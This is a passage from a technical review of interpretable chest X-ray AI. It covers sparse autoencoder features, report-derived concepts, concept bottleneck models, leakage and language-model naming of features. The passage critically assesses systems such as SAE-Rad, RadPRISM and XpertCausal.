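In the example, two pairs of features rebuild (2.6, 0.8) exactly. The true pair's activations add up to 3, while the other pair, an effusion of 3.2 with scoliosis of 1, adds up to 4.2, so the true pair has the lower penalty. In other cases, the wrong pair has the lower penalty. An effusion of 2 with scoliosis of 1 gives (1.4, 0.8), and so does an effusion of 0.8 with a pacemaker of 1. The second pair adds up to 1.8 instead of 3, so a patient with a curved spine would appear to have a pacemaker. Such mistakes should be rarer in a real embedding, because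 its hundreds of numbers leave room for directions that are much closer to right angles. A real encoder also only approximates the combination with the lowest penalty, since it computes each activation from a single weighted sum.

A sparsity penalty helps with the problem of rotated factors, which variational autoencoders cannot solve from images alone. If one feature is enough to describe an image, rotating the features by 45 degrees would require two, so the penalty rules out the rotation without any labels. But this works only for things that are usually absent. Most patients have no pacemaker, while every patient has a heart of some width, so sparse features should suit devices better than gradual differences in size.

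### Shrinkage, splitting and absorption

The penalty also makes activations too small. If a single feature's true activation is a and the autoencoder outputs f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. In an example from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who call this effect shrinkage, a = 1 and λ = 1, so the autoencoder outputs ½. A feature whose true activation is below λ/2 gets an activation of zero, so the autoencoder could miss a faint finding.

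The gated sparse autoencoder splits the encoder into two parts. One selects which features are active, the other estimates how strongly, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the first. On language models, this removed the shrinkage that the penalty causes in feature activations, and it needed about half as many active features for similar reconstruction quality. Top-K, a simpler remedy, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

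Sparsity causes other problems that matter more for clinical findings. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe three of them in language models, and each has an obvious counterpart on a chest X-ray:

- Feature splitting replaces a general feature with several narrow ones. Instead of one feature for effusion, there might be separate ones for left, right and large effusions.
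- Feature absorption leaves a hole in a general feature. An effusion feature might stay silent whenever the patient also has a drain, because a more specific feature covers those cases. A doctor would then see a feature that looks right on most films and fails on one kind of patient.
- Feature composition merges things that occur together, such as an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, because one active feature costs less than two.

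These problems get worse as the number of features grows. Bussmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only a third of the features in an autoencoder twice as large represented anything new.

Their remedy, the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, is named after nested Russian dolls. Its loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested sets of features:

‖v − v̂(first m₁ features)‖² + ‖v − v̂(first m₂ features)‖² + … + ‖v − v̂(all M features)‖²

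The first m₁ features have to reconstruct the embedding on their own, so they tend to be general. Later features can then be specific without creating gaps in what the earlier ones cover. The nested design makes reconstruction slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the design substantially reduces splitting, absorption and composition but does not remove every problem.

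Splitting and composition both seem to occur in chest X-ray features. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, trained a standard sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on embeddings from MedCLIP, a model that learned from radiographs and reports. About 30% of the features were never active. A medical language model, MedGemma, described each remaining feature from the images that activated it most, and *MedSAE* lists the 21 features whose descriptions best predicted new images. Four of the 21 descriptions are of a right-sided pleural effusion, with variations such as "possible loculations". Another four mention an enlarged heart, always together with pulmonary oedema or congested vessels. The features may be more specific than their descriptions, because the images that activate a feature most are likely to come from very sick patients with several findings.

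### SAE-Rad

Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) introduced the first chest X-ray system of this kind, SAE-Rad, in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*. SAE-Rad writes the Findings section of a report from sparse features. Its embeddings come from Rad-DINO, an image model that summarises a radiograph as 768 numbers. According to *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Rad-DINO's developers trained it without labels on 368,960 images from MIMIC-CXR and 223,648 from CheXpert.

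Abdulaal and colleagues trained a variant of the gated autoencoder on 239,931 frontal radiographs from MIMIC-CXR. It has 49,152 features, 64 for each dimension of the embedding. On average, 13.6 features are active per image, and the reconstructions account for 84.3% of the variance in the embeddings. Every feature was active on at least one image.

To describe a feature, the researchers took the ten images on which it was most active, gave the corresponding reports to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model, and asked it to find what the reports most consistently had in common. For a new image, Claude receives the descriptions of the active features and combines them into a Findings section. Neither the image model nor the language model needs further training. The researchers put the cost of training the autoencoder at $3.25, compared with about $4,000 for MAIRA-2, a leading report-writing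 model.

Many of the features that Abdulaal and colleagues show look like findings a radiologist would report, including scoliosis, opacities in both lungs, effusion on one side and a pacemaker. Others capture things that the usual fourteen labels don't cover, such as bowel obstruction, piercings, orthopaedic rods and electrodes implanted in the brain for Parkinson's disease. This is an advantage over factors learned from disease labels. Some features capture combinations, such as a right-sided jugular line together with wires from heart surgery, and one captures women's radiographs with no abnormality. The paper illustrates only a small number of the 49,152 features, so it is unknown how many match a single finding.

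The descriptions have their own weakness, because reports contain information that is not in the image. One SAE-Rad report describes a pacemaker as "unchanged from previous studies", which cannot be determined from a single radiograph. The phrase probably came from the reports that Claude read to write the descriptions. Radiologists may also seldom write about a feature that is really in the image. *Glyph*, a study of abdominal CT scans by Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), found that 397 of 4,285 sparse features from images, reports and laboratory tests predicted future disease. Nearly half of the image features among those 397 did not appear consistently in the accompanying radiology reports. A method that names features from reports would tend to misname them.

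### How good the reports are

Abdulaal and colleagues compared SAE-Rad with MAIRA-2 and CheXagent, a model trained on 1.1 million scans. They also compared it with a simple baseline that copies the report of the most similar training image. RadFact uses a language model to check the sentences of the generated report against the radiologist's report, and vice versa. The CheXpert score compares the fourteen labels extracted from the two reports, and BLEU-4 measures how many four-word sequences they share.

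| System | RadFact F1 | CheXpert F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied report | 30.0 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| CheXagent | 36.9 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| SAE-Rad | 37.2 | 34.3 | 1.9 |
| MAIRA-2 | 50.4 | 41.6 | 23.1 |

SAE-Rad had a much higher CheXpert score than CheXagent, but the copied reports also beat CheXagent by a smaller margin, so CheXagent is a weak baseline on this measure. On RadFact, SAE-Rad and CheXagent were level and well behind MAIRA-2. SAE-Rad's low BLEU-4 score matters little because it was not trained to imitate the hospital's writing style. All these scores also penalise correct statements that the radiologist left out. In one example from Abdulaal and colleagues, SAE-Rad mentioned a dialysis catheter that was visible on the radiograph but missing from the original report.

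They also varied the number of features. For this experiment they used only 60 test images and an earlier version of the instructions to Claude, so the scores in the next table are not comparable with those above.

| Features | Active per image | Variance explained | RadFact F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,576 | 15.1 | 79.2% | 29.5 |
| 24,576 | 31.8 | 84.7% | 30.2 |
| 49,152 | 13.6 | 84.3% | 33.8 |
| 49,152 | 28.4 | 88.5% | 29.7 |
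| 98,304 | 12.0 | 90.9% | 32.2 |
| 98,304 | 26.0 | 93.2% | 29.6 |

The middle-sized autoencoder gave the best reports. Abdulaal and colleagues suggest that small autoencoders learn features that are too coarse, while large ones learn features so specific that the reports don't contain enough detail to describe them. This would fit with feature splitting, but with 60 images the gap between 33.8 and 32.2 could easily be chance. They also conclude that sparser autoencoders do better, but this was true only at the two larger sizes.

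The autoencoder that reconstructed the embeddings most accurately produced some of the worst reports. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, found a more extreme case when they trained sparse autoencoders on CT and MRI embeddings from an untrained image model with random weights. Some of these autoencoders explained over 90% of the variance, but their features were poor at identifying anatomy, with an AUROC of at most 0.65, compared with 0.91 for the trained model's own embeddings. So the 84.3% for SAE-Rad is not evidence that its features are meaningful.

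A radiologist in the third year of specialist training corrected reports that SAE-Rad and two other systems had written on ten radiographs. The radiologist worked sentence by sentence and did not know which system had written each report.

| System | Sentences | Edited or deleted | Errors of significant clinical impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied report | 44 | 35 (80%) | 5 |
| CheXagent | 62 | 52 (84%) | 8 |
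| SAE-Rad | 59 | 45 (76%) | 3 |

The radiologist changed 132 of the 165 sentences, but most of the changes had no clinical importance. SAE-Rad did best, with three serious errors against five or eight for the others, but that is a small difference for ten patients and one reader.

The radiologist judged the reports without seeing the individual features. A report can be right even when a feature is wrong, because Claude may leave out a description that conflicts with the others. A poor description can also turn a good feature into a bad sentence. In another test on the 60 images, giving the system the reason for the examination and the patient's previous reports raised the RadFact score from 32.7 to 38.5 with the same autoencoder, so report scores depend on more than the features. Abdulaal and colleagues examined two features more directly by editing images of a pacemaker and an enlarged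 heart, which a later section discusses.

### CXR-LanIC

SAE-Rad has no disease classifier, so its features cannot explain a disease prediction. In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) took features from a model trained for diagnosis. They reasoned that these features would be relevant to clinical decisions, whereas features from a general model might describe anything in the image.

Tang and colleagues trained a classifier on 205,845 MIMIC-CXR images to predict labels that the CheXpert program had extracted from the reports. They focused on cardiomegaly, pleural effusion, pulmonary oedema, consolidation and atelectasis. They then trained transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict one set of numbers from another instead of rebuilding their own input. The input was a general embedding of the image joined to an embedding of its report, and the target was the classifier's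 internal embedding. Each transcoder had 15,000 features and kept the 32 largest activations. They trained 100 transcoders on slightly different samples, which gave 1.5 million candidate features.

They kept about 5,000 features that seemed consistent, were neither too rare nor too common, and looked clinically relevant (elsewhere the paper gives the number kept as 500 to 1,000). They sorted these into cardiac, pulmonary, pleural, structural, device and artefact groups, with 900 features in the last two. A logistic regression then predicts each disease from a weighted sum of 20 to 50 features.

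The evidence that this works is thin. The reported accuracy of 0.88 is for the original classifier, and Tang and colleagues give no figure for the logistic regression meant to replace it. As with CLAP, the figure also means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always answering "no". In the paper, naming the features with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and having radiologists check the explanations on 100 cases are both still planned steps. Names such as "enlarged cardiac silhouette" are therefore examples of what the features might turn out to be.

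Using report text is a more basic problem. A transcoder feature may be active because the report contains the word "cardiomegaly", even if nothing in the image activates it. The disease labels come from the same reports, so such a feature could predict them very well. There is also no report yet when a doctor needs help with a new radiograph.

### What a feature explains about a prediction

When a classifier is linear, there is an exact way to connect sparse features to its score. Suppose that it computes the score w·v + k from an embedding v, where w is a list of weights and k a constant. Replacing v with its reconstruction and the remaining error gives

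score = f₁(w·d₁) + … + f_M(w·d_M) + w·b + k + w·(v − v̂)

Each feature contributes its activation times w·d, which measures how far its direction points towards the disease. Suppose an effusion classifier in the earlier example uses only the first number, so that w = (1, 0). The effusion then contributes 2 and the pacemaker 0.6 to a score of 2.6. The pacemaker raises the effusion score only because the two directions overlap, which someone looking at the effusion feature alone would not see. The last term is the part of the score that the features do not explain. It may be large even when the reconstruction is good, since a small error can lie in the direction that the classifier uses.

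A general model like Rad-DINO gives a broad range of features, and this calculation is needed to find out which of them a particular classifier uses. The classifier may ignore a finding even when it can be read from the embedding. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained a Top-K autoencoder with 12,288 features on Rad-DINO's output. They selected the 120 features that best distinguished radiographs with a pneumothorax from those without, and a language model judged what each one showed. It gave 24 of them a score of at least 8 out of 10 for marking a drain, tube or line. When the researchers asked more broadly about cues that are not evidence of a pneumothorax, 38 features scored that high, including some for electrode leads, printed text and the border of the image. They had chosen training images in which every patient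 with a pneumothorax had a drain and nobody else did, so these proportions don't apply to ordinary data. The results still show that features from a model trained without labels can separate a disease label well without representing the disease.

Features from a diagnostic classifier are more directly related to its predictions, but they may reflect chest drains and labelling errors, as in any model trained on disease labels. The range of features is also likely to be narrower, since representing scoliosis would do little to help a model classify five other diseases.

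Another difficulty with CXR-LanIC is that its explanations describe the logistic regression, not the original classifier. They explain the original only if the two models usually agree, and for the same reasons. *AtomEx* (2026) at least measures agreement. It approximates an existing chest X-ray classifier with a simpler scoring model whose units are groups of image regions. For effusion and oedema, the simpler model reproduced the classifier's decisions with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on positive and negative decisions) of 94–95%. The groups corresponded to anatomical regions, and their sign indicated whether the tissue looked abnormal.

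Features can also be taken from models that write radiology reports. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies a Matryoshka autoencoder to an intermediate layer of MAIRA-2, and *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to steer medical models that combine images and text. These features may help explain why a model wrote a particular sentence. However, MAIRA-2 can also take in text about the patient, so a feature that is active at a layer where image and text have already mixed may reflect either.

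## Concepts learned from radiology reports and radiologists' lists

Researchers name sparse features after training, often with the help of the reports. They can also use report text during training, so that an image model learns which differences between radiographs radiologists write about. If they sort the text by topic beforehand, they can name each factor before training begins. A factor named in advance is usually called a concept. Its name makes clear what it is supposed to measure, but researchers still have to check whether it does.

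### Matching images with reports

Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, trained a model called CheXzero on 377,110 radiographs from MIMIC-CXR and the Impression sections of their reports, without any disease labels. One network turns an image into a vector and another turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training compares every image in a batch of N with every report in it. If s_ij is the cosine similarity of image i and report j, and τ is a constant, the loss for image i is

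−log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / (exp(s_i1/τ) + … + exp(s_iN/τ)) ]

This term is small when the image is much closer to its own report than to the others. A matching term covers the reverse comparison, from each report to the images.

To look for an effusion on a new radiograph, one compares its vector with those of two phrases, "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion". If the similarities are s₊ and s₋, the score is exp(s₊) / (exp(s₊) + exp(s₋)). For example, similarities of 0.30 and 0.27 give a score of 0.507. Such scores can rank patients well, and so have a high AUROC, but they are poor estimates of probability. Han, Wu and colleagues compared CheXzero with *CLEAR*, their 2026 image model, which is unrelated to the report-evaluation framework of the same name. On CheXpert test images, CheXzero's expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency,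 was 0.30.

CheXzero's average AUROC for five conditions on 500 CheXpert images was 0.889, against 0.931 for the best model trained with labels. Its average F1 of 0.606 was not statistically significantly different from the 0.619 of three radiologists. Tiu and colleagues did use labelled images to choose the training settings and the cut-offs for a positive answer. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, CheXzero's AUROC was at least 0.7 for 38 of 57 findings and at least 0.9 for six.

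The method depends on how radiologists phrase their findings. If they describe collapsed lung without writing "atelectasis", a prompt with that word may work badly. Negation can also cause errors. Han and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.139 for CheXzero on "no finding" in a Vietnamese dataset, far worse than guessing, presumably because the opposing prompt was "no no finding".

CheXzero also represents the whole image with a single vector. A variant trained on full reports predicted the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.936 and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) with an AUROC of 0.799. The vector therefore contains much information besides findings, and training does not assign any part of it to a particular finding.

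### RadPRISM and its nineteen concepts

In *RadPRISM*, Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) split each report by concept before matching it with the image. They used 323,562 radiographs of 114,573 patients at a Munich hospital, with reports in German.

1. Two radiologists drew up a list of 19 concepts: six kinds of device, the heart, the mediastinum (the central part of the chest), five lung conditions, two pleural, two vascular and two bony ones.
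2. A language model running inside the hospital copied out the passage of each report that concerned each concept and added a label. Three residents, doctors training in radiology, corrected its output on 200 reports. Against their corrections, the median F1 of the labels was 0.89.
3. Where a report did not mention a device, the researchers sometimes inserted a sentence such as "No pacemaker in place". They did the same for some diseases, if the radiologist had commented on more than 65% of the others.
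4. A frozen image model from the Rad-DINO family divides the radiograph into patches and describes each patch with numbers. For each concept, the system learns which patches to attend to and combines them into a separate vector.
5. Training matches each concept's vector with the passages on that concept alone. The total loss is (L₁ + L₂ + … + L₁₉)/19, where each L has the same form as CheXzero's loss. An image whose report has no passage on a concept drops out of that concept's term.

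The trained system gives three outputs for every concept: a yes-or-no answer, a map of the patches it attended to, and the most similar passages from old reports. A passage can contain details that the labels lack, such as which side an effusion is on or how sure the radiologist was.

To test whether splitting the reports helped, Drexel and colleagues trained the same image and text models on whole reports. The average AUROC on Munich images was 0.717, compared with 0.868 for RadPRISM. This comparison favours RadPRISM because the test labels came from the same language model and the same list as its training passages. On Stanford images with radiologists' labels, RadPRISM's average was 0.861 over ten conditions. CARZero, an earlier model that matches images with text, scored 0.025 higher on average.

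At equal image resolution, RadPRISM's point of highest attention fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined in 74.6% of atelectasis cases and 60.0% of effusions, compared with 17.2% and 21.4% for CARZero. For cardiomegaly, RadPRISM's figure was 98.3% at a higher resolution, similar to the human benchmark of 97.2%. The cardiomegaly result is weaker evidence that RadPRISM can locate findings, because the heart is large and always in roughly the same place, so a system that pointed at the same spot on every film might also do well.

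### The reader study

Six residents, supervised by two radiologists, then judged RadPRISM's outputs on 200 radiographs, half from Munich and half from Stanford. The table gives the share of outputs they accepted. Text outputs counted as accepted if at least one of the three best passages was correct. The figures for single concepts combine the two sets of images.

| Concept | Classification | Localisation | Text retrieval |
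|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 19 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Heart | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Pulmonary oedema | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Fracture | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

These estimates are probably generous. Only one resident judged each case, and could see RadPRISM's answer, which makes it easier to agree. Many of the concepts are also absent from most films, so a system that always answered "absent" would have scored well on some rows. The top passage alone, rather than the best of three, was correct in 65% of the Stanford cases and 69% of the Munich cases.

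Fractures are hard to detect because a broken rib may appear as a fine line, close to the limit of what a 518 × 518 pixel image can show. Drexel and colleagues also note that readers find fractures difficult even at full resolution.

The result for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lung tissue) is odder. RadPRISM's AUROC for it on Munich images was 0.936, one of the highest, yet the residents accepted 55% of its answers on the Stanford images and 72% on the Munich ones. Only 0.56% of the training images had a report passage about oedema. The AUROC covers only test images with a usable label, about 440 of 32,560. Fewer than half of those labels came from what a report said about oedema. The researchers inferred the rest, all negatives, because the radiologist had commented on most other diseases but not on oedema. The residents, by contrast, judged answers on every kind of patient. Evidently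 the model can achieve a high AUROC on a small, selected group and still answer poorly on other patients.

The residents accepted RadPRISM's yes-or-no answer more often when it agreed with the retrieved passage. A disagreement could therefore be used to flag one finding as doubtful without casting doubt on the others. This check would miss some errors, because both outputs come from the same vector and can be wrong together.

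### A radiologist's list as a bottleneck

RadPRISM describes findings and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. A concept bottleneck model also predicts disease, in two stages. The first stage predicts named concepts from the image, ĉ = g(x), and the second predicts disease labels from those concepts alone, ŷ = h(ĉ). If the disease prediction is wrong, a doctor can check the concepts to see which stage the mistake came from.

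*Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) describes XpertXAI, a model that predicts six labels in MIMIC-CXR from clinical concepts. A consultant radiologist read a sample of reports, picked out phrases that matter for diagnosis and grouped them by meaning into 17 concepts. Supplying the list took about 20 minutes. A program then searched 35,893 reports for the phrases, skipped negated mentions, and produced a concept label for every image. A network learned to predict the concepts from the images, and a decision tree learned to predict the disease labels from the concepts. The model shows the user the two highest-scoring concepts as its explanation.

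XpertXAI had an F1 of 0.86 on the disease labels, compared with 0.63 (or 0.74 elsewhere in the paper) for an ordinary classifier of the same network design. XpertXAI's bottleneck can only discard information from the image, so the higher score is surprising. It probably scored higher because 17 concept labels give the network more to learn from than six disease labels do, though a poorly trained classifier would produce the same gap.

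Some of the success is circular because the concept labels and the disease labels both come from words in the same report. The tree can often recover a disease label from the phrase that produced it. For example, the only concept for cardiomegaly is "enlarged heart", which is its definition. The concepts for pleural effusion include "effusion" and "fluid", and those for pneumonia include "infection", which is a diagnosis rather than a finding.

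Rafferty and colleagues compared XpertXAI, which uses the list, with XCB, a bottleneck model that discovers its own concepts in the reports. XpertXAI's top two concepts matched those in the report with an F1 of 0.82, while XCB's top five scored 0.70. The comparison is uneven because XpertXAI was trained on the same phrases used as the reference standard, and naming five concepts when a report contains one or two guarantees false positives. A radiologist also scored explanations for 40 films labelled as cancer and 20 healthy ones. XpertXAI's explanations were fully relevant for all the healthy films and most of the cancer films, though they occasionally confused masses and nodules. The researchers mention only one expert, so the radiologist who scored the explanations may also have written the list.

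An earlier version shows that the choice of concepts matters a lot. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2024), in *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays*, began with 28 concepts from a radiologist, including "lung cancer" itself. Accuracy, counting only the top-scoring concept, was 27.3%. The radiologist then merged the 28 into six, such as "mass" and "irregular hilum" (the hilum is where vessels and airways enter the lung), and accuracy rose to 97.1%. Merging was sensible because some of the original concepts were near-duplicates, but it also made the task easier and the explanations less specific.

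### Reasoning from disease to finding

The decision tree in XpertXAI can use any concept as evidence for any disease. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) replaces it with a model of how diseases produce findings. This system, XpertCausal, has 11 concepts and six labels: suspicious malignancy, pneumonia, pleural effusion, cardiac failure, pneumothorax and no relevant finding. One radiologist marked each of the 66 concept-label pairs as strongly linked, weakly linked or unlinked. Only 21 pairs are linked.

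The probability that concept k is present, given the patient's diseases, is

P(c_k = 1) = 1 − (1 − λ_k) × ∏ (1 − η_jk)

where the product runs over the diseases j that the patient has. Here η_jk is the chance that disease j produces the finding, and λ_k is the chance that it appears for some other reason. The formula, called a noisy-OR, treats the causes as independent, so the finding is absent only if every cause fails to produce it.

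Suppose cardiac failure enlarges the heart with probability 0.7, 5% of hearts are enlarged for other reasons, and 10% of patients have cardiac failure. The probability of an enlarged heart is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.715 with cardiac failure and 0.05 without it. By Bayes' rule, seeing an enlarged heart raises the probability of cardiac failure from 10% to 0.0715/(0.0715 + 0.045), or 61%. XpertCausal does this calculation over all combinations of diseases, using the concept probabilities from the image network. It explains a prediction by listing the concepts that shifted the probability most.

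Training adjusts the strength of each link, but the strength stays at zero for any unlinked pair. To see what this constraint adds, Rafferty and colleagues also trained a version with all 66 links adjustable.

| Model | AUROC | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal, with the radiologist's links | 0.797 | 0.711 | 0.008 |
| Same model, all links learned | 0.763 | 0.685 | 0.010 |
| XpertXAI | 0.736 | 0.680 | 0.025 |
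| Ordinary classifier | 0.683 | 0.612 | 0.038 |

The constraint raised the AUROC by 0.034, but without confidence intervals or repeated runs, it is hard to tell how reliable this gain is. The researchers had removed many healthy patients from the dataset used to measure calibration, so the calibration figures would change in a clinic where most X-rays are normal. The ordinary classifier seems weak, since the same network design predicted "enlarged heart" with an AUROC of 0.865 when trained on concepts.

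Without the constraint, the model learned that a pneumothorax produces the concept "unremarkable" with a strength of 0.46, and that suspicious malignancy produces it with a strength of 0.34. These relationships make no medical sense, but they may accurately describe the reports, because a radiologist who finds a pneumothorax often adds that the heart is unremarkable, and a phrase search could pick up that word. The radiologist's links prevent the model from using such a pattern, but they don't correct the faulty concept label.

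A single radiologist defined both the concepts and their links to diseases. Rafferty and colleagues defend this by saying that the concepts are standard findings and that one radiologist normally reports a film alone. This is reasonable for a concept such as an enlarged heart, but less so for the links. Another radiologist might have linked consolidation to cancer as well as to pneumonia, since some tumours look like consolidation. Radiologists have not yet formally evaluated the explanations.

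### What a fixed list gains and loses

With a list of concepts, nobody has to guess what a factor means. Radiologists can check in advance whether the model covers the findings their clinic cares about, and they can object to an item before training starts. Factors learned from disease labels alone don't have these advantages, and sparse features have them only after someone has described thousands of features.

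A fixed list of concepts misses any finding that is not on it. XpertXAI has no concept for a pacemaker, a drain or a broken rib, whereas SAE-Rad learned features for several devices without being given concepts for them. Even the Munich list of 19 concepts leaves a lot out. The language model put findings that did not fit the list, such as a raised diaphragm or air under the skin, into a separate field, which had text for about 75% of the images. RadPRISM did not train on that field. Broad concepts partly fill these gaps, but they tend to work poorly. For example, "other" bone findings, which include scoliosis and worn joints, had a text-retrieval score of only 0.64.

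Reports also provide uneven evidence about the items that are on the list. In the Munich archive, 94% of images had a report passage on pleural effusion, so the model was trained on many examples with and without an effusion. Only 7% had a passage on emphysema (damaged, over-inflated lung), and 98.6% of the labelled cases were positive, because radiologists seldom mention that emphysema is absent. The inserted sentences provide the missing negatives by treating a finding as absent when the report doesn't mention it, which is often wrong for some findings.

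Phrases from reports can also describe change since an earlier film, as one of SAE-Rad's did. Han and colleagues selected many such concepts for a bottleneck version of *CLEAR*, including worsened oedema and "Right apical pneumothorax reduced with chest tube in place". The second combines a finding, a device and a comparison with an earlier film.

### Information that leaks through a concept

A concept's score may carry information about the disease beyond the named concept. This is called leakage, and it undermines the main argument for a bottleneck, that the prediction depends only on the named concepts.

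If researchers train both stages together, the first stage could use signs elsewhere in the image to give enlarged hearts a score of 0.9 in patients with cardiac failure and equally enlarged hearts 0.6 in patients without it. Both scores are above 0.5, so the model would correctly label all these hearts as enlarged, but the second stage could still separate the two groups with a threshold of 0.75. A doctor would wrongly read 0.9 as meaning that the heart is very large or that the model is nearly certain it is enlarged.

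The usual precaution is to train the stages separately, as Rafferty and colleagues did. The first stage is trained without the disease labels, so training does not push it to encode them in a score. The second learns from yes-or-no concept labels, so it cannot learn to use small differences between scores. This prevents the kind of leakage in the example, but leakage can still occur in other ways.

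A concept can usually identify the finding it is named after while responding partly or largely to something else. One reason is the label itself. A radiologist who already suspects cancer may write "mass" where another would write "opacity", and a network trained on those words could learn part of the suspicion along with the finding. Another reason is correlation in the images. RadPRISM detected pneumothorax on Stanford films with an AUROC of 0.973, but its attention fell on the outlined area in only 10% of cases. That figure comes from few cases and has a confidence interval of 0 to 30%, but Drexel and colleagues still think the model probably relied on chest tubes and differences between the two lungs, because the thin line that defines a pneumothorax is barely visible at that resolution.

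The 28-concept model of Rafferty and colleagues may also be an example of leakage. Its top concept was right 27.3% of the time, yet its F1 for cancer was 0.757, close to the 0.780 of an ordinary classifier. The concept scores may therefore have carried information about cancer beyond the concepts themselves. Another possibility is that many of the concept errors didn't affect the cancer label. Of the 28 concepts, 24 indicated cancer, so a model that mistook a mass for a nodule would still reach the right label. Comparing predictions from the model's scores with predictions from the true concept labels would help to decide between these explanations, since scores that outperformed the true labels would have to contain extra information.

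The extra information in a graded score can be legitimate. A large effusion is more alarming than a trace of fluid, and a score that rises with the amount of fluid gives the second stage relevant information that a yes-or-no label would lose. This is a good reason to make severity a separate concept, but it doesn't justify a score that mixes severity with the presence of a drain.

Restricting the links between concepts and diagnoses, as in XpertCausal, addresses this problem more directly. If the link between "enlarged heart" and pneumothorax is fixed at zero, information about a pneumothorax cannot pass through that concept. It can still pass through "absent lung markings", which is strongly linked to pneumothorax and whose score could be affected by a chest drain in the image.

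An anonymous reviewer raised a broader form of the objection in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* for CLEAR. CLEAR compares a radiograph with observations taken from reports, and the reviewer pointed out that a high similarity does not verify that the finding is present. Han and colleagues replied with two experiments. In one, three radiologists rated 130 pairs of concept and disease. They judged 89.8% of CLEAR's top-ranked concepts relevant to the diagnosis and none to be artefacts of the dataset. These ratings show that the concepts make sense for the disease, but not that the scores reflect the findings, since radiologists would still rate "pneumothorax" as relevant if its score were driven entirely by drains.

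The other experiment is stronger. CLEAR's classifier for an enlarged mediastinum was relying on concepts about atelectasis. When the researchers removed those concepts without retraining the model, the AUROC rose from 0.727 to 0.784. The concept scores therefore affected its predictions, and their names helped the researchers find and correct a mistake. The reviewer accepted the revision but regarded the remaining limits as inherent in the design. Removing a concept by name helps only when the unwanted information has its own concept. If the pneumothorax score includes the drain, for example, the drain can't be removed separately.

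## Naming a factor and testing the name

Removing an unwanted concept by name, as Han and colleagues did with CLEAR, works only if the name is right. The features of a sparse autoencoder start without names, and there are too many for radiologists to examine one by one, so researchers use language models to name the features and test the names.

### The detection score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, developed the procedure that most medical studies adapt. They designed it for features of language models, but the steps are similar for chest X-rays:

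1. Run the model on a large collection of samples and record how active the feature is on each one.
2. Show a language model samples on which the feature is active, and ask for a short description of what they have in common. The samples may be radiographs, reports or both.
3. Give the description to a second language model, the judge, along with new samples, about half of which activate the feature. The judge marks the samples that fit the description, without knowing which ones are active.

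The detection score measures how well the judge's marks match the feature's activity. Suppose the description is "pleural effusion" and the test uses 100 radiographs where the feature is active and 100 where it is not. The judge marks 90 of the active ones and 40 of the inactive ones. Precision is 90/130 = 0.69 and recall is 0.90, so F1 is 0.78. Accuracy is (90 + 60)/200 = 0.75.

A judge that guessed at random would get an F1 of about 0.5, but one that marked every sample would get 0.67, because its precision would be 0.5 and its recall 1. A description vague enough to fit any radiograph can therefore reach 0.67. Accuracy doesn't have this problem, since marking every sample gives an accuracy of 0.5.

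Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive samples also makes a name look better than it is. If the feature is active on 1% of radiographs, a collection of 10,000 contains 100 active and 9,900 inactive ones. At the same rates as before, the judge would mark 90 of the active radiographs and 3,960 of the inactive ones as fitting the name. Only 2.2% of the marked radiographs would activate the feature.

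The score also depends on which active samples the researchers choose. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest activations were concise and specific but fitted weaker ones less well, while descriptions based on the full range were sometimes too broad. For example, the strongest activations of an effusion feature might all come from very large effusions, and a description based on them would miss patients with a trace of fluid. When people rated 81 descriptions of language-model features, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the detection score.

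### Naming the features of MAIRA-2

The largest test of this kind in chest radiography used MAIRA-2, the report-writing model. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the model's middle layer. Each sample was one position in the model's input, such as a piece of a word or the end of an image. The input text included the reason for the examination, any earlier report and the radiologist's own findings.

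For each feature, the general language model GPT-4o wrote a description from 50 samples, half from the top tenth of the feature's activations and half on which the feature was inactive. GPT-4o then judged the description on 200 samples from other patients. Bouzid and colleagues scored 16,299 features this way, or 99.5% of the total. They point out that most earlier studies report only on selected features, which makes it hard to know what proportion to expect.

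Only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. The remaining half fell in between, a range that a vague description can reach without identifying anything. Recall was consistently higher than precision, so the descriptions tended to fit too many samples.

| Description, paraphrased | F1 |
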